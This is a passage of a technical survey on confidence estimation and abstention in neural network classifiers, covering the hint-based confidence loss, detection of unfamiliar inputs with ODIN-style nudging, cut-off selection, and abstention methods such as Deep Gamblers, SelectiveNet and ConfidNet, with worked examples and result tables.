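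Nielsen's *Source code for neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss* sets half of the confidences to 1 before it calculates the penalty. Images without hints then have a penalty of zero, and the best c stays at 0.29. But these zeros also lower the average penalty that the code compares with the budget, so a budget of 0.3 permits an average penalty of 0.6 on the images that receive hints. The same β therefore allows more help than it would if the penalty used every original c.

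Nielsen's code also adjusts λ, which starts at 0.1. At each step, the code divides λ by 1.01 if the penalty is below the budget and by 0.99 otherwise. Each step changes λ by about 1%, but one pass over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, enough to change it by a factor of about 50.

A library's version of the loss may include none of the repairs. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.conf* has a fixed penalty weight, with a default of 1, and neither a budget nor the 50% rule, though it does clip very small probabilities so that their logarithms stay finite. It also sums the classification loss over the batch but averages the penalty, although its documentation describes averaging. In a batch of 128 images, the default weight thus amounts to a λ of 1/128, or about 0.008. With that λ, the best c is 0.01 for an image with p = 0.2, and only 0.08 for one with p = 0.9. The network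 can take hints with almost no penalty, so it has little reason to learn. Averaging both terms, or multiplying the weight by the batch size, restores the intended λ.

### An experiment with overlapping classes

DeVries and Taylor trained small networks on points in a plane to see what the confidence output learns. The points follow the XOR pattern, in which each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners. Added noise makes the classes overlap along the boundaries between corners. Each dataset had 500 training points. The networks had three layers of 100 units, followed by separate branches for class and confidence, and the budget was 0.3 throughout.

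Confidence was low where the two classes mixed and high where only one occurred. The loss should produce this pattern, because no prediction in the mixed regions can give every point's label a high probability.

More noise raised the lowest confidence anywhere in the plane, so the networks seemed surer of their most doubtful regions when the data was worse. The fixed budget for the average penalty explains this. Suppose a network is fully confident on 90% of the points and equally unsure of the other 10%. An average penalty of 0.3 allows each unsure point a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence of c = 0.05. If noise makes half of the points unsure, each can have a penalty of only 0.6, and c can't fall below 0.55.

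DeVries and Taylor conclude that noisier datasets may need a larger budget to keep confidence near 0 for mistakes and novel inputs. When they raised the budget, the region of low confidence spread to cover most or all of the noisy area. A cut-off chosen for one dataset may therefore not suit another, even with the same β. This experiment covers only ambiguous points. DeVries and Taylor tested whether c is low for novel inputs in separate experiments on photographs.

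### Confidence for pixels, measurements and words

Researchers still use the method to train image classifiers. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) includes it as one of three training methods in a comparison of confidence scores. Other researchers have adapted it to outputs more complicated than a single label.

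One such task is segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, trained networks to outline skin lesions and to output a confidence c for each pixel. A second network then received the photograph, the outline and the confidence map, and predicted how well the outline matched one drawn by an expert. Its AUROC for separating acceptable outlines from failed ones was 88.3% with the confidence map and 79.8% without any map. A map of ordinary softmax scores gave 88.4%, so learning c from hints had no advantage over using a score that every network already provides.

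Angus and colleagues did the same for street scenes, but fixed λ at 0.5 instead of using a budget. They found that learned confidence seemed mostly to mark the boundaries between objects, because that is where the network makes its mistakes. This matches the XOR result, since a pixel on the edge of a car could belong to either the car or the road. It also makes unfamiliar objects harder to find, because low confidence may only mean that a pixel is near an edge. Segmentation became slightly less accurate, with the average overlap between predicted and true regions falling from 0.672 to 0.656 with one network and from 0.793 to 0.766 with another.

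*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) trains a confidence output without hints. Its network predicts a turbine's emissions, a quantity rather than a class. During training, a formula turns the size of each prediction error into a target between 0 and 1, and the confidence output c learns to match that target. This is simpler to train because c is meaningful without balancing a hint penalty against the main loss, but the builder has to decide how large an error should count as unreliable.

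The most thorough adaptation is for machine translation, where a network writes one word at a time and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each position. In *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) added a confidence output at each position and applied the same mixture and penalty to each word. They still gave hints on half of each batch, but changed two other parts of the method.

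- **Price.** Hints early in training made the translations much worse. Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the budget with a schedule on which λ starts at 30 and decays exponentially. At λ = 30 the best c is never below 0.97, so the network gets almost no help at first. On their larger datasets, λ fell to about 1.1 by the end of training.
- **Position of the branch.** They compute confidence from the lower three of the decoder's six layers. When they used the top layer for both tasks, translation suffered, most of all when the program searched through many candidate translations. The English–German score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 27.3 to 25.6 when the search widened from 4 candidates to 100. The ordinary network improved by half a point.

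Lu and colleagues tested their network on translations that professional translators had rated from 0 to 100. The network computed its confidence in each word of these translations, which it had not written itself. The table gives the correlation between each score and the human ratings. The dropout score here is the average word probability over 30 runs, and the supervised model learned from human quality ratings.

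| Score | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.514 | 0.529 | 0.179 | 0.258 |
| Learned confidence | 0.557 | 0.569 | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 0.583 | 0.553 | 0.197 | 0.288 |
| Supervised model | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Learned confidence beat the network's own probabilities in all four language pairs, and roughly matched the dropout score with one run instead of 30. The supervised model did even better, so human ratings are worth using when they are available. All the correlations were low for the two pairs that translate from English.

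Learned confidence had a larger advantage over softmax probability for single words. Two graduate students marked the words in 250 translations from Chinese as right or wrong. Learned confidence was higher for a right word than for a wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with 73% for softmax probability and 87% for dropout.

Lu and colleagues also used c during training to adjust label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by moving a small share of the target probability from the right word to all the others. They smoothed more where learned confidence was low and less where it was high. On Chinese–English translation, this raised the BLEU score from 45.8 with standard smoothing to 46.6.

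Finally, they replaced increasing numbers of words in the target sentences of a German–English training set with random ones. Confidence was lower for sentences with more replaced words, and the average over the whole dataset fell as the noise increased. In the XOR experiment, noise instead raised the lowest confidence. The two results are compatible because a budget holds the average penalty near β however noisy the data is, while a fixed schedule for λ lets average confidence fall. For a builder who wants c to reflect the overall quality of a dataset, it is therefore better not to use a budget, or at least to record λ, which rises when the network would otherwise exceed its budget.

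## Using hint requests to detect unfamiliar inputs

When a network trained with hints is in use, a builder can treat a low learned confidence c as a request for help. DeVries and Taylor also treat it as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Training uses only familiar images, so it doesn't guarantee that low confidence indicates an unfamiliar one. They therefore tested this on several collections of unfamiliar images.

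### From confidence to a flag

The detector compares c with a cut-off δ:

flag the input as novel if c ≤ δ, and answer otherwise

An optional step can make familiar and novel images easier to separate. Before applying the rule, the program nudges the image towards higher confidence:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇_x(−log c))

Here x is the list of pixel values, and −log c is the confidence penalty from training. The gradient ∇_x gives the rate at which the penalty changes with each pixel value. The formula uses only the signs of these rates, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in the direction that raises c. The program then runs the network again on the adjusted image and compares the new c with δ. The class label can still come from the original image.

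The nudge raises c for novel images too, so it helps only if c rises more for familiar ones. For a small ε, the change is approximately

log c(x̃) ≈ log c(x) + ε · Σ_k |∂ log c / ∂x_k|

The sum measures how steeply log c changes with the pixels. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a familiar and a novel image both have c = 0.40, but the sum is 300 for the familiar image and 100 for the novel one. The nudge raises c to 0.54 for the familiar image and 0.44 for the novel one, so a cut-off of 0.5 now separates them.

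The idea of nudging the image comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their detector, ODIN, works on an ordinary trained classifier and nudges the image towards a higher softmax score instead of a higher c. They found that, among images with the same softmax score, the score tended to have a steeper slope for familiar images. DeVries and Taylor likewise observed that the nudge raised c more for familiar images. Both results come from particular networks and datasets, so another kind of novel image may respond differently.

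ODIN also divides the logits by a very high temperature, usually 1,000, which makes the ranking of inputs depend almost entirely on the top logit's average lead over the others. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a logit of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for each of eight other classes, while a novel image has one logit of 7 and nine of 2. The dog has the lower ordinary softmax score, 0.88 against 0.94, because cat is a close second. But the dog's average lead is 9.1 and the novel image's is only 5, so the dog ranks higher at T = 1,000. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where familiar images often resemble one or two other classes and differ sharply from the rest.

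### The 2018 experiments

DeVries and Taylor tested detection on the same networks whose accuracy they had compared: a DenseNet, a WideResNet and the older VGG13. The familiar images came from either CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They tested learned confidence on the five copies of each network trained with the confidence output, and the softmax score and ODIN on the five trained without it.

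The novel images came from TinyImageNet, which covers 200 classes of object, and from LSUN and iSUN, which show scenes such as bedrooms and churches. DeVries and Taylor made them the same size as the familiar images, 32 × 32 pixels. They produced two versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, one by shrinking whole images and one by cutting out small patches, and they shrank the iSUN images. Together these five sets contain 48,925 images. Two further sets consisted of random noise.

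The table gives false acceptance at 95%, in percent, over the five sets of real images combined. Lower is better.

| Familiar data | Network | Softmax score | Learned confidence | ODIN | Learned confidence, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DenseNet | 12.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 15.7 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 40.9 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
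| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 36.1 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 41.6 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 11.2 |

Learned confidence beat the softmax score in all six rows. On CIFAR-10, false acceptance fell by more than half with VGG13, but only from 40.9% to 28.9% with the DenseNet. The nudge made almost no difference on SVHN but a large difference on CIFAR-10. With the nudge, learned confidence also beat ODIN in every row except the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where ODIN accepted 7.8% of novel images, compared with 16.2% for learned confidence.

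The combined set leaves out the noise images, on which VGG13 did badly. Trained on CIFAR-10, it accepted 65.7% of one kind of noise and 84.1% of the other using learned confidence, compared with 20.7% and 31.1% using the softmax score. A higher cut-off would have caught most of this noise but refused more familiar images. The other two networks accepted less noise with learned confidence than with the softmax score, so the problem isn't common to all hint-trained networks. Still, a detector can halve false acceptance on photographs and more than double it on noise, so a builder who expects broken sensors should test on noise separately.

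### How hard the novel images were

*CSI* (2020), a paper on novelty detection, reports that faulty resizing left artificial noise in some of these novel images, the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet images that researchers commonly used, so simple image statistics can detect them. The cut-out patches don't have this fault, and learned confidence still did better on them. With VGG13 on CIFAR-10, it reduced false acceptance from 42.4% to 20.8% on the TinyImageNet patches and from 38.9% to 23.6% on the LSUN patches. But a patch of a larger photograph also looks quite unlike a CIFAR-10 picture, which shows a whole object.

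In a harder test, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as novel data. ODIN lowered false acceptance only from 84.1% to 81.1%, compared with a drop from 72.9% to 22.7% for the same network on TinyImageNet patches.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested the two kinds of shift separately in *Generalized ODIN*. They trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested a version of ODIN that needs no novel images for tuning. It detected rough line drawings of the same kinds of object (a covariate shift) better than the softmax score did, with an AUROC of 96.4% compared with 78.8%. It was worse than the softmax score at detecting photographs of other kinds of object (a new-class shift), with an AUROC of 69.9% compared with 75.1%.

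DeVries and Taylor didn't include such a test, so their results suggest only that learned confidence can detect images from visibly different collections. Later benchmarks have also been less favorable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for example, found that learned confidence was among the best scores for spotting mistakes on familiar images, but other scores did better on novel ones.

### Choosing the size of the nudge

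Another limitation of the nudged results is that DeVries and Taylor chose ε, for both ODIN and learned confidence, by testing values on 1,000 held-out images from each novel set. This makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but a builder usually has no sample of the novel inputs that will arrive. The unnudged columns are closer to what a builder could expect, because the cut-off for false acceptance at 95% depends only on familiar images.

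Liang and colleagues found that a nudge tuned on one of their novel image sets usually worked about as well on another. With the DenseNet, however, tuning on LSUN patches instead of shrunken TinyImageNet images raised false acceptance of the shrunken images from 7.5% to 14.9%. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found more variation among newer detectors, where changing the tuning set could even change which detector performed best.

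The nudge can be tuned without novel images. Hsu and colleagues try six values of ε on held-out familiar images and keep the one that gives the highest total score after the nudge. This needs no labels, and a builder could choose c the same way, but detection can be much worse. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN tuned this way accepted 48.1% of shrunken TinyImageNet images, only slightly better than the softmax score's 52.6%. The published figure for ODIN tuned on novel images was 7.6%, though the comparison is rough because the two ODIN figures come from different training runs. On CIFAR-100, the version tuned without novel images did better on two of three novel sets.

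Mondal and colleagues instead create novel data from the training set. They leave out some classes, train a network on the rest, and tune the detector to distinguish the omitted classes from the others. They repeat this with different classes left out, choose the settings that work best on average, and apply them to the network trained on all the classes. On CIFAR-10, they left out between one and five classes and trained 50 extra networks. Most detectors did about as well as when tuned on the benchmark's own tuning images. On the more difficult novel sets, a detector based on distances to training images had an AUROC of 90.5%, compared with 90.6% when tuned on the benchmark's images. But the AUROC of a detector with seven adjustable settings fell from 89.7% to 86.8%. Using this method with a hint-trained network would also require training every extra network with hints.

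### Setting the cut-off without novel examples

DeVries and Taylor warn that even a small change in δ can greatly affect the quality of the detector. If a builder has some novel examples, they recommend choosing the cut-off with the lowest detection error:

detection error = ½ · (share of familiar inputs flagged) + ½ · (share of novel inputs accepted)

Without novel examples, the builder runs the network on held-out labelled images, treats the correctly classified ones as familiar and the misclassified ones as novel, and chooses the cut-off δ with the lowest error. The table gives the detection error, in percent, on real novel images after setting δ each way, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

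| Network | Softmax, cut-off from novel images | Softmax, cut-off from mistakes | Learned confidence, cut-off from novel images | Learned confidence, cut-off from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| WideResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG13 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

The stand-ins work tolerably, but they reduce the performance of learned confidence more than that of the softmax score. With the DenseNet, the softmax score becomes the better of the two.

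In every test, the cut-off chosen using the network's mistakes was higher than the best cut-off for detecting novel images. The detector therefore rejects more familiar images than necessary, but the same cut-off is also suitable for catching mistakes. An accurate network makes few mistakes, however. At the WideResNet's error rate of 3.46%, 1,000 held-out images yield only about 35 mistakes, which is too few to set the cut-off precisely.

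A builder can also fix the share of familiar inputs to refuse, such as 5%, and read δ off a sorted list of held-out familiar scores. This requires neither novel images nor labels. The held-out images must be ones that the network has not trained on. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set cut-offs on training data to flag 10% of familiar inputs, across 96 combinations of data and model. The detectors flagged 19.4% on average. Cut-offs from held-out familiar data gave the intended 10%. (Balachandran calls a flagged familiar input a false positive, while DeVries and Taylor use that term for an accepted novel one, so readers should check which error a paper means.)

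### How many flagged inputs are novel

The workload depends on how common novel inputs are, but false acceptance and AUROC don't. Novel images outnumbered familiar ones by almost five to one in the combined CIFAR-10 test, but they may be rare in use. Balachandran describes low rates of novel inputs as normal in production and tests rates down to 1%.

Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 1% of them are novel. The VGG13 detector uses learned confidence without the nudge, and its cut-off accepts 95% of familiar images.

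- Of the 100 novel images, it accepts 19.2% and flags about 81.
- Of the 9,900 familiar images, it flags 5%, or 495.

It therefore refuses about 576 images, of which 81, or 14%, are novel. The softmax score would flag the same 495 familiar images' worth of false alarms and about 58 novel images, so 11% of its refusals would be novel. The share depends heavily on the mix:

| Novel share of inputs | Images refused | Novel images among them | Novel share of refusals |
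|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 576 | 81 | 14% |
| 10% | 1,258 | 808 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,290 | 4,040 | 94% |

A better detector can't improve the first row much at this cut-off. Even a detector that caught all 100 novel images would still flag 495 familiar ones, so only 17% of its refusals would be novel. Raising that share requires a lower δ, which flags fewer familiar images but misses more novel ones. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of novel inputs the builder expects, and how many novel inputs the detector catches when it may refuse only, say, 0.5% of familiar ones. The 2018 figures don't include a detection rate for a limit that low.

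The detector catches 81 of the 100 novel images, all of which would otherwise get through, but people also have to review 495 familiar images. If the detector is used only to catch novel images, it is worth using only when missing a novel image is more than about six times as bad as reviewing a familiar one (495 / 81). Detection error doesn't reflect this tradeoff, because it gives the two groups equal weight however rare one of them is.

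Some of the 495 false alarms are useful because the classifier would have got those images wrong. Liang and colleagues examined this for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, with an ODIN cut-off that accepted 80% of familiar images. The network correctly classified about 98.5% of the accepted familiar images and about 82% of the rejected ones. By these figures, the rejected 20% contained about three quarters of its mistakes on familiar images. A request for help is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but it is weak evidence that the input is novel when novel inputs are rare.

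This also makes it risky to feed flagged inputs back into the detector as examples of novelty. Balachandran tested detectors that automatically add the most novel-looking inputs to a stored collection and score later inputs against it. When only 1% of inputs were novel and they arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "novel" examples were actually familiar inputs after a few batches. The detectors then scored other familiar inputs as more novel, stored more of them, and separated novel from familiar inputs less well than if they had never updated. A person should therefore confirm that a flagged input is novel before anyone uses it to retrain or adjust the detector.

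## Other ways to train a refusal

The hint method trains a network to refuse by giving it part of the right answer in exchange for a penalty. Other researchers soon published different ways to train a refusal score. Some add an "abstain" class to the network's existing classes, and others add a separate output that selects which images to answer. A third option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to assess it. All of these methods train only on familiar, labelled images, but they use different losses and so reward refusal differently.

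### An extra class with a penalty

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) introduced the deep abstaining classifier in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, mainly to deal with wrong labels in the training set. If a network can abstain on a mislabelled image, training pushes it less strongly towards the wrong label.

A digit reader of this kind has eleven outputs. Write r for the probability on "abstain", and q_i for the probability of digit i after removing r and rescaling the other ten to add up to 1. The loss for one image is

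loss = (1 − r) · (−log q_right) − α log(1 − r)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which shrinks as r grows. The second is the penalty for abstaining, and α sets its size. For fixed q, setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

best r = 1 − α / (−log q_right), or 0 if that is negative

The blurred 3 from earlier has a probability of 0.52 for 8 and 0.20 for 3, so its ordinary loss is −log 0.20, or 1.61. With α = 0.5, the loss is lowest at r = 0.69, where it is 1.08. Abstaining reduces the loss only if q_right is below e^(−α), which is 0.61 here.

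The network keeps learning from images on which it abstains. At r = 0.69, the gradient that pushes up the logit for 3 has size 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.25. The size is 0.8 in ordinary training and 0.06 in the hint example with the same probability. Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that this gradient never pushes down the logit for the correct class.

α is difficult to set because, as the paper also proves, long training with a fixed α drives the abstention rate to either 0 or 1. When α is very small, the network abstains on everything and stops learning. When it is larger, the network eventually memorises even the wrong labels, q_right rises above the limit on every training image, and abstaining no longer reduces the loss. The paper's remedy is to train without abstention for some time, then start α well below the level at which abstaining stops reducing the loss, and raise it steadily. This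 prevents the network from abstaining on everything, but it can still memorise the labels if training continues long enough. The builder therefore has to monitor its accuracy on held-out images with clean labels and stop training before that happens.

In one experiment, researchers put a smudge on 10% of the training photographs in a ten-class collection and gave those photographs random labels. Even the best prediction of a random label has an average loss of log 10, or 2.30, which makes abstaining on those photographs attractive. The network learned to abstain on most smudged test photographs and on almost no others. When the researchers removed the smudge from one of the smudged test photographs, the network classified it correctly.

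So the network learned "smudged" much as it would learn any other class, from many examples that shared a visible feature. It refused smudged pictures even when the animal was easy to recognise. The abstain class depends on the training data containing a recognisable kind of unreliable image, so it suits builders who have such data.

The method is also useful for cleaning data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, an ordinary network reached 85.4% accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues removed the 41% of training images whose labels still disagreed with the abstaining classifier's predictions, and trained a new network on the rest. It reached 90.7%, close to the 91.0% they got by removing exactly the randomised images.

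### An extra class as money held back

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, also add an abstain class, but their loss treats the outputs as bets on a horse race. A gambler with a stake of 1 divides it among the horses and may keep some of it. A bet on the winner pays o times the amount, the other bets are lost, and the money held back keeps its value. In the same notation as before,

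loss = −log[o · (1 − r) · q_right + r]

The quantity in brackets is the gambler's money after the race. The main setting is the payoff o, which should lie between 1 and the number of classes. If o is below 1, betting always loses money. If o is above the number of classes, betting evenly on every class always makes a profit, so the gambler has no reason to hold any money back.

The table shows both losses for the blurred 3 (q_right = 0.2) and a clear digit (q_right = 0.9), with α = 0.5 and o = 2.2. A negative loss means the gambler made money.

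| r | Penalty loss, q = 0.2 | Betting loss, q = 0.2 | Penalty loss, q = 0.9 | Betting loss, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0.82 | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.69 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.06 | 1.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.99 | 2.32 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −0.01 |

Both losses are lower when the network answers the clear digit. For the blurred digit, the penalty loss is lowest at r = 0.69 and rises without limit beyond that, while the betting loss keeps falling until the network holds back everything.

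That holds for one image with a known label. Like c in the hint method, r has to suit all the images that the network can't tell apart. Suppose that images like the blurred 3 are an 8 52% of the time, a 3 20% of the time, and each of the other digits 3.5% of the time. The best strategy is then to bet only on 8 and hold back

r = (1 − p_max) / (1 − 1/o) = 0.48 / 0.545 = 0.88

When it is best to bet on just one class, r depends only on the highest class probability, so ranking images by r gives the same order as ranking them by a softmax score with correct probabilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can calculate the best r from the class probabilities without training for it, but they argue that training with the loss helps the network learn better internal features.

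With a payoff above 2, the best strategy on a two-way tie is not to abstain at all. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8 and can't be anything else. At o = 2.2, betting half the stake on each returns 1.1 times the stake every time. Holding money back only reduces that profit, so the best r is 0, although any answer will be wrong half the time. Builders therefore have a reason to check two-way ties, which are the most familiar kind of ambiguous image.

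A more immediate problem is that training can collapse, leaving a network that abstains on every input. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. At o = 2.2, its bets therefore return only 22% of the stake, and it does better by abstaining. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues saw this collapse at every payoff they tried below 6.3. They avoided it by using the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes over the data, and a payoff of 2.2 then worked best. The builder can choose any coverage without retraining by setting a cut-off on r.

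### A separate output for a target coverage

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) train the network for a coverage that the builder chooses in advance. They compare this to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies them all.

SelectiveNet has three outputs on top of shared features. The first predicts the class. The second, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that selects which images to answer. The third also predicts the class but serves only during training. The loss for the first two outputs is

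loss = Σ(g · ordinary loss) / Σg + λ · max(0, c − average g)²

where c is the target coverage, and λ is 32 in their experiments. The first term is the average loss on the selected images, and the second penalises selecting too few.

Suppose that four images have ordinary losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6, and that c is 0.75. Selecting all four gives a loss of 0.55. Dropping the worst gives 0.20, with no penalty. Dropping the two worst lowers the average to 0.15 but adds a penalty of 32 × 0.25², or 2. The loss is therefore lowest when the network drops one image.

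The third output classifies every training image, and its ordinary loss counts for half of the total. Without it, the network would concentrate on a convenient subset of the data before learning useful features, and would probably choose the wrong subset.

A network trained for a coverage of 75% answered 80% of new images on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network with a softmax cut-off chosen on its training images was further off, at 64%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the mismatch by choosing a cut-off for g on held-out images, which don't need labels. By their formula, 5,000 such images are enough to keep the true coverage within about 2 percentage points of the target with a probability of at least 95%.

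They trained a new network for each target coverage, which takes a lot of computation, but fewer networks may be enough. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for 80% coverage had an error rate of 2.40% when they used it at 90%, about the same as the 2.43% of the network trained for 90%. Larger changes in coverage raised the error more. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70% and 0.42% for the ordinary softmax score.

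*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem with the selection output, which uses training losses to learn which images to drop. A large network can classify nearly every training image correctly, so those losses are all small and no longer show which new images will be difficult. The hint method has the same problem with small datasets, so DeVries and Taylor crop and mask their training images.

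### Predicting the probability of the right class

Confident mistakes get high softmax scores, so *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring confidence by the probability the model gives the right class instead. For the smudged 7 that the digit reader mistook for a 1, this probability is 0.02, while the softmax score is 0.97.

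If the right class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the answer must be right. If the right class has a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one, so the answer must be wrong. Between these limits, the answer can be right or wrong. With ten classes, if the right class has 0.4, the answer is right when the runner-up has 0.3 and wrong when another class has 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found that, in practice, the right class's probabilities for right and wrong answers overlapped little.

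Nobody knows the right class of a new image, so they train a second network, ConfidNet, to predict its probability:

1. Train the classifier as usual, then freeze it.
2. Feed its internal features into five new layers that output a number ĉ between 0 and 1.
3. Train those layers on the same training images to minimise (ĉ − p_right)².
4. Make a copy of the classifier's feature layers and adjust the copy to improve ĉ further.

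ConfidNet doesn't change the classifier, so a builder can add it to a system already in use without altering any of the system's answers. It requires extra computation, because after step 4 every image passes through two sets of feature layers. A follow-up paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that making the confidence network deeper doesn't improve it.

Corbière and colleagues report better detection of mistakes than with the softmax score on every dataset and network they tried, with the clearest gains on small networks and simple data. But their guarantees apply to the actual probability of the right class, and ConfidNet only estimates it. The squared loss teaches it the average of that probability over images that look alike. If the classifier's probabilities are already correct, this average is the sum of their squares, which can rank images badly:

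| Class probabilities | Highest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The answer to the second image is more likely to be right, but a perfectly trained ConfidNet would refuse it first. With only two classes, the two measures always give the same order. Any advantage of ConfidNet therefore has to come from cases where the classifier's probabilities are wrong and its internal features show it. Memorisation is a problem here too, because a classifier that fits every training image gives ConfidNet a target near 1 for all of them.

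### Targets that follow the network's predictions

In *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020), the abstain class has no fixed price. Every training image has a target t, which starts at 1, and the loss is

loss = −t log p_right − (1 − t) log p_abstain

As long as t is 1, this is ordinary training. After a set number of passes over the data, 60 by default, each further pass moves t towards the network's own prediction by setting it to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times p_right. If the network keeps giving an image's label a probability of 0.2, t falls to 0.48 after ten of these passes and 0.30 after twenty, and the loss increasingly rewards abstaining on that image. t stays near 1 for images whose labels the network predicts with confidence.

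This gives the abstain class a direct signal about which images are doubtful, and averaging over many passes makes that signal steadier than a single prediction. The method also creates a feedback loop, because a network that abstains more on an image gives its label less probability, which lowers t again. The averaging therefore has to start late enough for the predictions to be useful, but before the network memorises wrong labels.

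Huang and colleagues measured this in a version without the abstain class, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. Accuracy was 89.6% when the targets began to move after 20 passes through the training data, 92.6% after 60 and 88.8% after 100. They warn that the method can do worse than ordinary training when the network is too small to fit the data.

### Published results on CIFAR-10

Three of these papers used the same version of the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, so comparing their results shows how the field developed. The table gives the error rate, in percent, on the images each method answered.

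| Method | No refusals | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 6.79 | 2.89 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| SelectiveNet (2019) | – | 2.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Deep Gamblers (2019) | 6.12 | 2.19 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Self-adaptive training (2020) | 6.05 | 1.93 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

At 90% coverage, each network answers 9,000 of the 10,000 test images. About 260 of those answers are wrong with the softmax score, and about 174 with self-adaptive training. At 70% coverage, the best and worst methods differ by about eight mistakes in 7,000 answers, too small a difference to rank them.

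Some of the gain comes from better classification, because the networks from Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training make fewer mistakes even when they answer everything. They also refuse a larger share of the images they would get wrong. Refusing 10% of the images removes about 62% of a network's mistakes with the softmax score, 68% with Deep Gamblers and 71% with self-adaptive training.

The comparison in the table is less controlled than it appears, because the later papers copied the earlier figures instead of retraining every method. Each new method also changes both how the network is trained and the score used for refusing, so the table can't show which change caused the improvement.

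### Ranking the same networks by softmax score

A simple experiment is to train a network with one of these losses and rank the images twice, once by its refusal output and once by its highest class probability. The classifier is the same both times, so any difference between the rankings comes from the score.

Mishra and colleagues took this idea from earlier research and applied it to SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars (photographs of different car models), and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the error rate in percent, first with the method's own refusal output and then with the softmax score.

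| Dataset | Coverage | SelectiveNet, own | SelectiveNet, softmax | Deep Gamblers, own | Deep Gamblers, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 17.7 | 16.4 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 10.4 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.0 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 16.3 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 18.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10% | 4.0 | 0.2 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
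| Stanford Cars | 90% | 34.3 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 50% | 15.5 | 15.4 | 21.8 | 14.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 10% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 7.3 |

On CIFAR-100, SelectiveNet's own output barely helps to pick out the safest images. As coverage drops from 50% to 10%, the error rate hardly falls with that output, but it falls to 1.1% with the same network's softmax score. Deep Gamblers does even worse on ImageNet-100, where using its own output to refuse half the images only lowers the error rate from 20.8% to 18.9%. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The exception is Stanford Cars, where SelectiveNet's two scores perform equally well.

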